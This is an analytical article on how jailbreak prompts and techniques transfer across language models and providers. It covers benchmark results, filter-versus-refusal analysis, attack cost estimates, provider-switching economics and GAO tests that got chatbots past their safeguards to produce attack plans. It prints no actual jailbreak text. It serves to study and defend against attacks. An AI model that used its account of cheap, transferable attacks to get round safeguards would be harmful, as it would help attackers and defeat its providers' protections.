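Reasoning usually made the jailbreak less effective. It cut the success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and from about 20% to zero on the newer Kimi K3. At least 86% of K3's reasoning traces explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. Reasoning did not protect Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which used it to work out more detailed harmful answers.

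Gemini, Grok and Kimi models answered a fair number of the plain requests without a jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179, mostly with a note that the information was public knowledge, but it answered none when they came inside the jailbreak. The uplift was therefore about minus 8 percentage points, apparently because the jailbreak made harmless-looking requests more suspicious.

In about a dozen cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro began to comply and then repeated itself endlessly, which the judge scored as zero even though no safeguard had intervened. All these figures come from a single run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

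### Telling filters from refusal training

The researcher estimated how often filters had intervened by counting the calls that returned an empty answer from the API. This method can miss some interventions, because a provider may send a short refusal message instead of an empty answer. With reasoning on, for example, 115 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 179 answers were under 40 tokens long. These could be messages from a filter or brief refusals by the model.

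The contrast was sharpest between Meta's models, where the prompt succeeded almost every time on Llama 4 Maverick, an older model with published weights, but never on the newer Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's service returned nothing for 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts with reasoning off, and for all 179 with reasoning on. The researcher suspected that a reasoning monitor caused the difference. If so, comparing a model with and without reasoning can also mean comparing a service with and without one of its filters.

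Even here, the blocks explain only part of the result. With reasoning off, 65 jailbreak prompts got a non-empty answer, but none of those answers was fully harmful. Muse Spark's training may have stopped those 65 prompts, or a filter may have replied with a message. The jailbreak also seems to have made the filter less effective, since Meta's service blocked about 82% of the plain requests but only 64% of the same requests inside the jailbreak.

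On Grok models, the filter blocked 30% to 41% of the plain requests but none of the jailbreak prompts. So a prompt can get past a filter that its author may never have tuned it against. Recent Grok models nevertheless refused nearly all of these requests, although Grok 4 had been among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025. The safeguard that worked seems to have been closer to the model than the filter was, and a biological-risk flag often appeared in the visible parts of the model's reasoning just before a refusal.

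The jailbreak worked every time on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5. The filters that Anthropic developed in the meantime do not seem to explain all of this change. The API blocked about half of the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but it returned no empty answers for Haiku 4.5, which still never complied.

Haiku's result suggests that better refusal training alone can stop this prompt. If that is also true of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, the prompt's success rate against them would still have been zero without their filters. The filters may have blocked many prompts that the models would have refused anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from a final success rate how much each layer contributed, and they cannot switch off the filters on a closed service to find out.

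Another possible explanation is that providers had prepared for this particular prompt. In September 2025, the researcher began reporting it to companies that had a way to receive reports. Providers could have trained later models to resist it or close variants, so that resistance may not extend to new prompts.

### The same prompt for different reasons

The prompt had six components, and the researcher tested what each one contributed by removing it and leaving the rest as unchanged as possible. These tests were run only without reasoning and did not include the newest models.

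The same component of a prompt could matter much more on one model than on another. Removing the most important component lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to almost zero. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing it lowered the rate by 49 points, to 47%. Five of the six components were important on at least one model. The sixth had no noticeable effect on any model, which surprised the researcher.

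A prompt can therefore transfer to many models without exploiting a weakness that they all share. If one part of the prompt defeats the safeguards on model A and another part defeats those on model B, the full prompt will work on both, but a version trimmed to what A requires might fail on B. Attackers who develop a prompt on a single model cannot know which parts are unnecessary there but needed on other models.

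A provider that trains a model or filter to recognize one component might stop the prompt on its own service, but other companies might learn little from this about what would stop it on theirs. The researcher removed only one component at a time, so the experiment cannot establish how the components work together. Two components that each look unimportant could be substitutes for each other, and removing both would then have a large effect.

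### Trying the prompt on small models first

Most filters try to recognize a jailbreak from its text or from the main model's answer. Cai and colleagues propose using transfer itself as the warning sign. If a jailbreak designed for a large model also works on a very small one, a provider can try each incoming prompt on the small model and see what happens. The safeguard has three steps:

1. A small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the prompt.
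2. A filter checks each draft together with the prompt. If the draft model refuses, that also counts as a warning.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts raise a warning, which means at least four of the 20, the service refuses the request. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model.

The quality of the drafts matters little because users never see them. The researchers used draft models with 125 million and 135 million parameters to protect three much larger open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. Many jailbreak prompts led to unsafe drafts at least occasionally, but harmless prompts almost never did.

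With the better of the two draft models, the safeguard reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with using the same filter on the prompt alone. The reduction averaged 57% for an attack method that adds a string of nonsense to the request, but only 7.7% for one that produces readable prompts. Compared with a filter that waited for the large model's full answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, but the results varied so much that the safeguard must have missed more attacks than the full-answer filter in some cases.

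Drafting and checking took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, far less than a large model takes to write a complete answer. The time saved would be smaller compared with filters such as Anthropic's, which check an answer while the model is still writing it. The draft safeguard also blocked about 2% of harmless test prompts, the same share as the filter without drafts, which would mean many refusals on a service with millions of users.

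The safeguard's protection depends on how often a jailbreak transfers to the small model. If each draft independently has a 30% chance of being flagged, the safeguard catches the prompt about 89% of the time. That rate falls to 59% if the chance per draft is 20%, and to 13% if it is 10%. Refusing a request after a single flagged draft would raise the 13% to 88%, but a harmless prompt with a 0.2% chance of a false alarm on each draft would then be blocked 4% of the time.

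Strong attacks often work on weaker models, as they did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, but a very small model may not understand the prompt. If it can't decode a cipher, its drafts may be harmless nonsense, and the safeguard will pass the prompt on. Cai and colleagues found that transfer rates stayed roughly level as the number of drafts rose.

An attacker who knew about the safeguard could look for prompts that work on the large model and fail on the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into tokens differently. If attackers managed it anyway, the safeguard would have given them a reason to develop prompts that work on only one provider's model.

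## Reused prompts, reused techniques and adaptation to a provider

An attacker who has broken one provider's model can reuse that work against another provider's model in three ways. They can resend the exact prompt. They can keep only the technique, such as role-play, and write a new prompt around it. Or they can repeat the search that found the prompt, either by trying variations by hand or by running a program that writes and tests prompts. Resending a prompt takes almost no effort. A new search may take thousands of queries, but it can find prompts suited to the new provider's safeguards.

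### Two studies from 2023

Early research gave conflicting answers about whether exact prompts transfer. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 85 public jailbreak prompts, some written specifically for ChatGPT, on ChatGPT and two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They replaced the product names so that each prompt addressed the right chatbot. They used the prompts to ask questions from four categories that all the companies banned, such as illegal activity and adult content, repeating each question ten times and checking the answers by hand.

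The prompts succeeded 21.12% of the time on ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and 7.13% with GPT-4, but only 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat. These percentages may be too high, because they imply 1,700 queries per category on each service, while the paper's design would produce 4,250. The mismatch affects all four figures equally, so the prompts still succeeded more than 50 times as often on GPT-3.5 as on Bard.

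Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and tested 55 of them, five from each of the 11 largest groups of related prompts. On each of six models, the best prompt succeeded at least 91% of the time, although people had originally designed the prompts for ChatGPT. The averages over all 55 prompts look less impressive next to baseline compliance:

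| Model | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 27.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 24.3 points |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 17.9 points |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 8.4 points |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 2.7 points |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 1.3 points |

The baselines are high because the questions covered 13 categories from OpenAI's usage policy of the time, including political lobbying and financial advice. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the plain lobbying questions and 80% of the financial ones. Dolly answered most questions of every kind. Much of the apparent transfer therefore consisted of answers that the models would have given without a jailbreak prompt.

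On questions about illegal activity, the jailbreak prompts raised the share answered from 5% to 52% for GPT-3.5 and from 13% to 49% for PaLM 2, a Google model. PaLM 2's average increase is small partly because the jailbreaks lowered its answer rate on other topics, such as lobbying, where it fell from 99% to 72%.

On questions about illegal activity, similar prompts succeeded 49% of the time on PaLM 2 and about 0.5% of the time on Bard. High baselines cannot explain this gap. A more likely reason is that Shen and colleagues used models through developer interfaces or ran them on their own machines, while Deng and colleagues used finished chatbots. Deng and colleagues concluded that Bard and Bing Chat checked answers for forbidden content while the model was still writing them.

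Filters that strong would have been unusual in 2023. Shen and colleagues tried three publicly available filters on GPT-3.5, and the best, OpenAI's own, lowered the average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points. Google and Microsoft may have had much stricter filters, or models that were better at refusing these prompts. The studies also used different prompts and questions, and they reported different success rates, 21% and 69%, even on GPT-3.5, which both tested.

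The same difference in what researchers test persists. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis describes testing closed models through the companies' own services for its December 1 safety index, but running open-weight models locally without filters. This reasonably represents what an attacker can reach, but a closed model's higher score may come from its filters instead of its refusal training.

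### Why patches hit exact prompts hardest

In November 2023, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate of the 55 jailbreak prompts fell from 67.1% to 10.3%. Baseline compliance, measured without a jailbreak prompt, hardly changed, going from 41.3% to 41.6%. The new version was therefore no stricter about the questions themselves, but it was much better at detecting the jailbreaks. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was inside one of the prompts that no longer worked.

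Shen and colleagues had also sampled 129 less popular prompts from smaller groups. These still succeeded 16.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for the main prompts, and three of them succeeded more than 80% of the time. Small automatic changes to the wording of the main prompts raised their average to between 27% and 39%, so the patch depended partly on the exact text.

A provider can easily collect a jailbreak prompt that thousands of people have shared, train a model or filter to reject it, and test later models with it, as OpenAI does with known jailbreaks. Blocking one exact prompt inconveniences few honest users, because hardly anyone needs the same text for another purpose.

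Blocking a technique is harder because people also use the same techniques for harmless purposes. They use role-play to write fiction or rehearse a job interview, and programmers routinely work with encoded text. The provider has to separate harmful uses from harmless ones, and customers notice every time it refuses a harmless request.

A search procedure is even harder to block because the provider has not yet seen the prompts it will produce. But the provider can make searching slower and more expensive by limiting attempts and banning accounts. Deng and colleagues left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their comparison partly because it suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks.

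Old jailbreak prompts keep working if providers don't patch them. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

A prompt that has not circulated can also transfer well, as the private prompt tested on 23 models did. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to leading systems. Whether an exact prompt transfers depends partly on how many people have seen it and whether the target's provider has acted on it.

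The target may also change between two tests. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio sent the same biology prompts to models from ten developers over about a month. Most scores stayed flat, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless questions to about 57%.

### How FAR.AI tested known techniques

Large tests of techniques are rarer than large tests of exact prompts. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They usually rewrote what they found instead of copying it, because they expected providers to have patched the widely shared originals.

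The collection contains 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions that can accompany it, 17 ways of converting it into another form and six fixed follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, of which the researchers tested 1,500. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500, favoring techniques that tend to work but not tailoring them to any model or domain.

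Each combination is a fixed template that can hold any request. The researchers prepared 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that stated no motive, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were more general and had an obviously harmful purpose.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

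1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and continue if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 other requests, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it a universal jailbreak if at least 54 succeed, which is 75%.

The first stage discards few good candidates. If the requests are independent, a combination that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of failing this stage.

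The model GPT-5.4-mini checked how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a success.

The tests ran in June and July 2026 through the providers' own APIs, so they included the providers' filters. The researchers set the models to reason at or near their highest level, but used a medium level for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the first stage. If anything, less reasoning should have made these two easier to jailbreak.

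### Four models and what it cost to break them

The table gives the results for the four newest models tested. A combination counts once if it was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert choices | Average cost per universal jailbreak | Estimated cost of finding the first one in a domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
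| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |

About 6% of random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5 and about 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 77% and 46% of the expert's choices. The expert's experience with other models was thus very useful, even though the expert had not adapted the combinations to either model.

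Baseline compliance cannot explain these results, though it explained much of the transfer in 2023. The researchers sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

The providers' filters explain part of the pattern. Anthropic's API blocked every plain request before Fable 5 could answer it. The APIs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of the biology requests, but few in most other domains. Biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. Request blocking doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, at least in chemistry. Its API blocked fewer than 3% of the plain chemistry requests, yet no combination was universal in that domain, so the model's refusal training or a filter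 on its answers must have stopped the jailbreaks.

The average cost in the table is the total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found by random search. But an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to find and confirm the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The estimate assumes an attacker who discards most candidates after eight requests and tests the rest on about 100. It also corrects for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

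Where the researchers found no working combinations, they calculated a bound on how common these could be. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so working combinations are probably rarer than that on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But 0.3% of the 100 million combinations is 300,000, so a very large number could still work even if they are too rare to find easily by random sampling.

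FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), emphasizes the gap between $58 and more than $14,000, but these figures come from different calculations. Based on the estimated cost of the first jailbreak for each model, Fable 5 was at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5 and at least 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ratios exclude biology, where all four models have only a lower bound.

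The announcement also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report does not support this, since it requires success in only one domain and found no universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The average cost in cyber, Grok's cheapest domain, was $24.

All these estimates cover API fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the time needed to build such tools and the accounts an attacker might lose. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost.

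### How the judge's errors affect the counts

To check the automatic judge, Timm and colleagues labeled 600 answers by hand. The judge agreed with the final human labels on 89% of them. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes, which makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If a jailbreak really works on a share t of requests and these error rates apply evenly, its measured success rate is

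0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

To reach 75%, t has to be about 98%. The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low.

The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and never count as universal. The misses cannot have been that even, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses may make the newer models look stronger in biology than they are.

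The judge's miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because none of the 200 hand-labeled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success. However, a few missed successes would not close the gap between 385 and zero.

Neither the judge nor the human labelers checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so a detailed, relevant answer could count even if it was wrong.

### Techniques that worked on both weak models

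A technique can appear in many successful combinations without contributing anything. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated each technique's lift, the success rate of combinations that include it minus the success rate of those that do not. In their examples, three techniques raised success on both Grok and Gemini in all five domains, while three others helped only in some cases. The expert had concentrated on a few techniques with positive lift, while random search wasted many attempts on techniques that made no difference or lowered the success rate.

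Whole combinations must have transferred as well. Of the same 500 expert choices, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 385 + 231 − 500 = 116 were universal on both. The transfer rate was therefore at least 116/231, or 50%, from Gemini to Grok, and between 30% and 60% from Grok to Gemini. A combination counted as transferring may have succeeded in different domains on the two models.

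The random and expert combinations also tended to succeed most often on the same models and domains. Across the ten pairs of model and domain, their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively but did not find a different kind. An attacker who knows which techniques work on one poorly defended model may therefore need to adapt them little for another. The lack of any universal jailbreak on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this knowledge is much less useful against well-defended services, at least for fixed templates.

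A provider's newer model is not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology combinations that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it had about as many or more universal jailbreaks in the other four domains.

### Newer models since July

FAR.AI planned to update its leaderboard with each major release, but the July figures predate many of the models now in use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers several of these models, using attacks from public contests. For chemical weapons, the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

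These rates cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts, because a single successful answer is much easier to get than a template that works on three quarters of a domain. Small differences between the rates also become large over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent and the provider did not intervene, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts at the chemical test would be about 43% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 90% on Gemini 4 Neon.

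The order of the providers may have changed too. In August, the security company F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), much as FAR.AI had. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists the newer Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. F5's method differs from FAR.AI's, so this does not show that Grok 4.7 would pass the July tests, but Grok 4.5's results are a poor guide to its successors.

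### Searching again at a new provider

FAR.AI left out methods that adjust a prompt in response to the target's answers because they cost too much to run on 1,500 combinations. Timm and colleagues note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence that those models would resist an attacker who adapts prompts to their answers.

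In the 2023 experiments, searching for new prompts worked much better than reusing public ones. Deng and colleagues trained a language model to write jailbreaks and rewarded it for prompts that worked. Its prompts succeeded 14.51% of the time on Bard and 13.63% on Bing Chat, compared with 0.40% and 0.63% for the public ones. The search procedure doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the training data also included a prompt that the researchers had designed to work on all the services.

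People also search for jailbreaks by hand. Shen and colleagues identified 28 user accounts that kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced nine prompts each on average. Users this persistent can continue after a patch blocks one of their prompts.

Better safeguards make jailbreaks take longer to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributed this increase to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

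The most effective way to search for a jailbreak also differs between providers. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single prompts with attacks spread over several messages on 15 models. Using several messages raised the success rate by more than 54 percentage points on Gemini 3 Pro and on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but lowered it on all three Amazon Nova models. The rate also rose on models that rarely failed on single prompts, from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. A transfer test that sends only single prompts could therefore rank providers quite differently from one that allows several messages.

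### What a refusal reveals

An attacker adapting a prompt has to work out why the last version failed, and some providers' refusals reveal more than others. In tests by Deng and colleagues, refusals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included the policy that the request had broken, and follow-up questions produced more detail. Bard and Bing Chat refused without explanation.

Naming the policy behind a refusal can show how the service interpreted the request, though it reveals little about the written rules, which are already public. The user whose image generator rejected the word "headshot" could have fixed the request at once if the message had mentioned violence. An attacker would learn from the same message which part of a disguise had failed.

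More detailed feedback favors the attacker even more. Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.3. If the provider displayed the score, an attacker could see how close each blocked version of a prompt came to passing. An honest user would gain little from the score, because they couldn't tell from it what was wrong with the request.

The low success rates on Bard and Bing Chat are not evidence that withholding explanations for refusals protects a service. Deng and colleagues had collected the 85 prompts beforehand and did not revise them after each refusal, so explanations could not have helped them. Both chatbots also seem to have had filters that ChatGPT lacked. The later automated search still succeeded about one time in seven, because a search can build on the prompts that work without any explanation of why the others failed.

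Refusing without explanation has some value if it forces an attacker to make more attempts, particularly at a provider that bans accounts. But it also harms honest users, who may give up after one refusal and can hardly appeal a decision without knowing what it was about. An invented explanation, of the kind some Reddit users suspected, is even worse for honest users.

A provider could compromise by naming the broad category and offering an appeal, without revealing the score or the words that triggered the filter. It could give more detail to customers whose identity and work it has checked. To find out how much these explanations would help attackers, researchers would need to have two groups adapt prompts against the same service, one with explanations and one without, and count the attempts each group needed.

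## Switching providers instead of adapting the prompt

An attacker who meets a refusal doesn't have to rewrite the prompt. They can take the same request to another company. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues from this that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. The argument needs four premises:

1. Attackers can reach several providers.
2. The providers' models are about equally useful for the harm the attacker has in mind.
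3. A refusal costs the attacker little.
4. Nobody sees one attacker's attempts across companies.

If all four hold, a careful provider protects only its own service, because attackers switch to a careless one. FAR.AI describes this outcome as less certain, since an attacker who goes from model to model may find a weak one, but may first settle for something less severe or attract the attention of security staff.

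Switching is worthwhile partly because jailbreaks transfer imperfectly, so a prompt that fails on one model may work on another. In the earlier example, 50 of the 200 prompts work on model A, 20 work on model B and 15 work on both. Of the 180 that fail on B, 35 (19%) work on A. Of the 150 that fail on A, only 5 (3%) work on B. An attacker therefore gains far more by switching to the weaker model than to the stronger one.

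### The attacker's cost as a minimum

Suppose it costs c₁ to get the harmful answer from the first provider, c₂ from the second, and so on. An attacker who can choose freely among n providers pays the lowest of these:

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

FAR.AI estimates that a first universal jailbreak costs the least for Grok 4.5 in every domain except biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the next cheapest, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far more expensive. The table applies the formula to some hypothetical improvements.

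| Change in safeguards | Lowest cost outside biology |
|---|---|
| None | $102 to $206 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol become ten times as expensive to break | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro becomes as expensive as Fable 5 | $102 to $206 |
| Grok 4.5 becomes as expensive as Fable 5 | $307 to $581 |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both become as expensive as Fable 5 | Over $14,200 |

Only a change to Grok 4.5 would raise the attacker's minimum cost, and fixing Grok alone would raise it by less than $500 because Gemini is the next cheapest to jailbreak. In biology, the minimum is already over $14,200.

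The formula assumes that the attacker knows which provider is cheapest to break. An attacker who doesn't know also pays for failed attempts. Suppose they try the four models in random order and give up on each after $250. On average, they try one and a half of the three stronger models before Grok, so they waste $375 before spending another $102 to $206 on the jailbreak that works. The total of $477 to $581 is still far less than $14,200. A public ranking like FAR.AI's could save the attacker the $375, though it also puts pressure on the companies at the bottom.

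Some attackers will never switch providers, and for them the difficulty of breaking the weakest service is the wrong measure. Suppose attackers can break two of four equally popular services. Out of 100 attackers, 60 only try the service they already use, and 40 keep switching until something works. Half of the first group and all of the second succeed, which makes 70. If the harder to break of the two weak services then fixes its safeguards, 15 more of the attackers who never switch will fail, and the total falls to 55, even though the weakest service is as easy to break as before. FAR.AI considers it unlikely that an attacker would give up after one refusal, but it gives no figures for how many switch.

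### When the models differ in capability

The easiest model to jailbreak may be unable to do what the attacker wants. If a task requires capability k, the minimum should cover only the models that reach that level:

C(k) = the lowest cᵢ among providers whose model has a capability of at least k

Suppose model X has a capability of 40 and costs $100 to break, model Y has 60 and costs $500, and model Z has 80 and costs $15,000. A task that requires 30 then costs the attacker $100, one that requires 50 costs $500, and one that requires 70 costs $15,000. Stronger safeguards on Z would raise only the cost of tasks that require more than 60, but no other model can do those tasks. The protection also depends on Z's competitors. If X's developer releases a model with a capability of 80 and the same weak safeguards, the cost of the hardest task falls from $15,000 to $100.

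A single capability score is a simplification, since a model can be strong in chemistry and weak in hacking. The exploit in the June dispute over Fable 5 was easy enough that weaker models could produce it too, so an attacker who wanted only that exploit had no reason to break Fable's filter.

Many real attackers also manage without the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including break-ins by criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in these operations apart from one case of distillation (training another model on a model's output). It credits safeguards with greatly reducing these two models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.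 But Fable came out only in June and was then offline for almost three weeks, so it had less time to attract attackers than the older models did.

One criminal group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, clearly did care which model it used. After breaking into an AI vendor's systems, the group attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to do so, but none worked.

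### Access, refusals and bans

The same group broke into a vendor and stole its working API keys for more than one AI company, which shows how easily a capable attacker can reach several providers. People running influence operations used VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts to hide who was using Claude. These methods weaken any safeguard that depends on knowing a user's identity or country. Restricting a model to customers the company has checked, as with Mythos, is a stronger measure.

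An account ban sets an attacker back more than a refusal, which wastes only one query. The attacker loses the account, and the company's investigators may learn how the operation works. But a ban at Anthropic doesn't close any account the attacker has at OpenAI. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Bans are therefore a routine part of enforcement, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the people behind those accounts came back under another name or moved to a competitor.

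Stolen API keys make bans even less effective. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely on stolen keys. Traffic from a stolen key appears to come from its legitimate owner until the provider cancels the key, and the attacker then loses nothing of their own.

Moving an elaborate operation to another provider takes some work. Several groups in Anthropic's report had built up saved instructions, records of earlier sessions and software that called Claude automatically. Much of this is ordinary text that another model could read, but the attacker would have to test it again, and the new model might refuse different steps. GTG-50020 had less to rebuild because part of its attack software ran through a gateway, a program that passes requests to a model and can be quick to switch to a different one.

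At least one actor responded to a refusal by changing the request. This person, who produced Russian state-aligned propaganda in the Central African Republic, wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. When Claude refused, the actor used claims from anonymous sources instead. This is a single case, and Anthropic could observe it only because the actor kept using Claude.

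Companies have some knowledge of what happens on other services. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate, and a tip from an outside investigative group led it to the propaganda operation. But such sharing follows an investigation, so an attacker who tries four services in one afternoon would probably finish before any of the companies had told the others.

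### The limit that open-weight models set

Suppose every hosted service had perfect safeguards. An attacker could still download an open-weight model and remove its refusal training. For any task that such a model can do, hosted safeguards can raise the attacker's cost only as far as the cost of using the downloaded model:

C(k) ≤ cost of using an open-weight model with a capability of at least k

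If that cost were $1,000, raising the cost of breaking every hosted model from $14,200 to $50,000 would gain nothing on these tasks. The last row of the table above would also change from over $14,200 to $1,000.

Attackers may not need to remove the refusal training if an old public jailbreak still works, as one did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Open-weight models are also spreading quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to GovConExec. Most people who download a model have no harmful purpose.

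Hosted safeguards are still useful despite this limit, because some tasks are beyond current open-weight models. Large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents a hosted copy instead may face the host's filters. If an open-weight model catches up with a hosted one after six months, the hosted model's safeguards have given defenders up to six months to prepare, for instance by repairing the flaws that the model can find. Defenders have less time to prepare as the gap between open-weight and hosted models narrows. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that Chinese models are rapidly catching up with the leading American ones, and that many of them are cheap and easy to deploy.

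### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October 16 and made public on November 18, describes the design:

1. Investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.
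2. They used usage statistics to pick the four most-used platforms as of April 2026.
3. They assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random, two to each, and gave each platform a letter so that readers could not tell which was which.
4. They prompted each platform for a plan and tried to get past any safeguards they met.
5. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, as far as they could do so safely.

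All four platforms resisted at some point, with safeguards that included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged all four plans viable, but they contained flaws. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have made the targets in another hard to see.

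The information in the plans was not new, but according to GAO, the platforms assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take. Measuring the time saved precisely would require a second group of investigators to plan the same attacks without AI. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If a platform's safeguards failed in half of such attempts, a single failure would not be surprising. Four platforms like that would all fail about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the results are better evidence about the four as a group than about any one of them. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, since they are identified only by letters and the platforms did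 not all face the same scenario.

The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models or safeguards since the tests. Google noted that the investigators had used earlier models. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The tests took place before the release of Fable 5, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak on that model. The methods also differed, since GAO's investigators needed one plan from each platform and could spend hours on it, whereas FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks.

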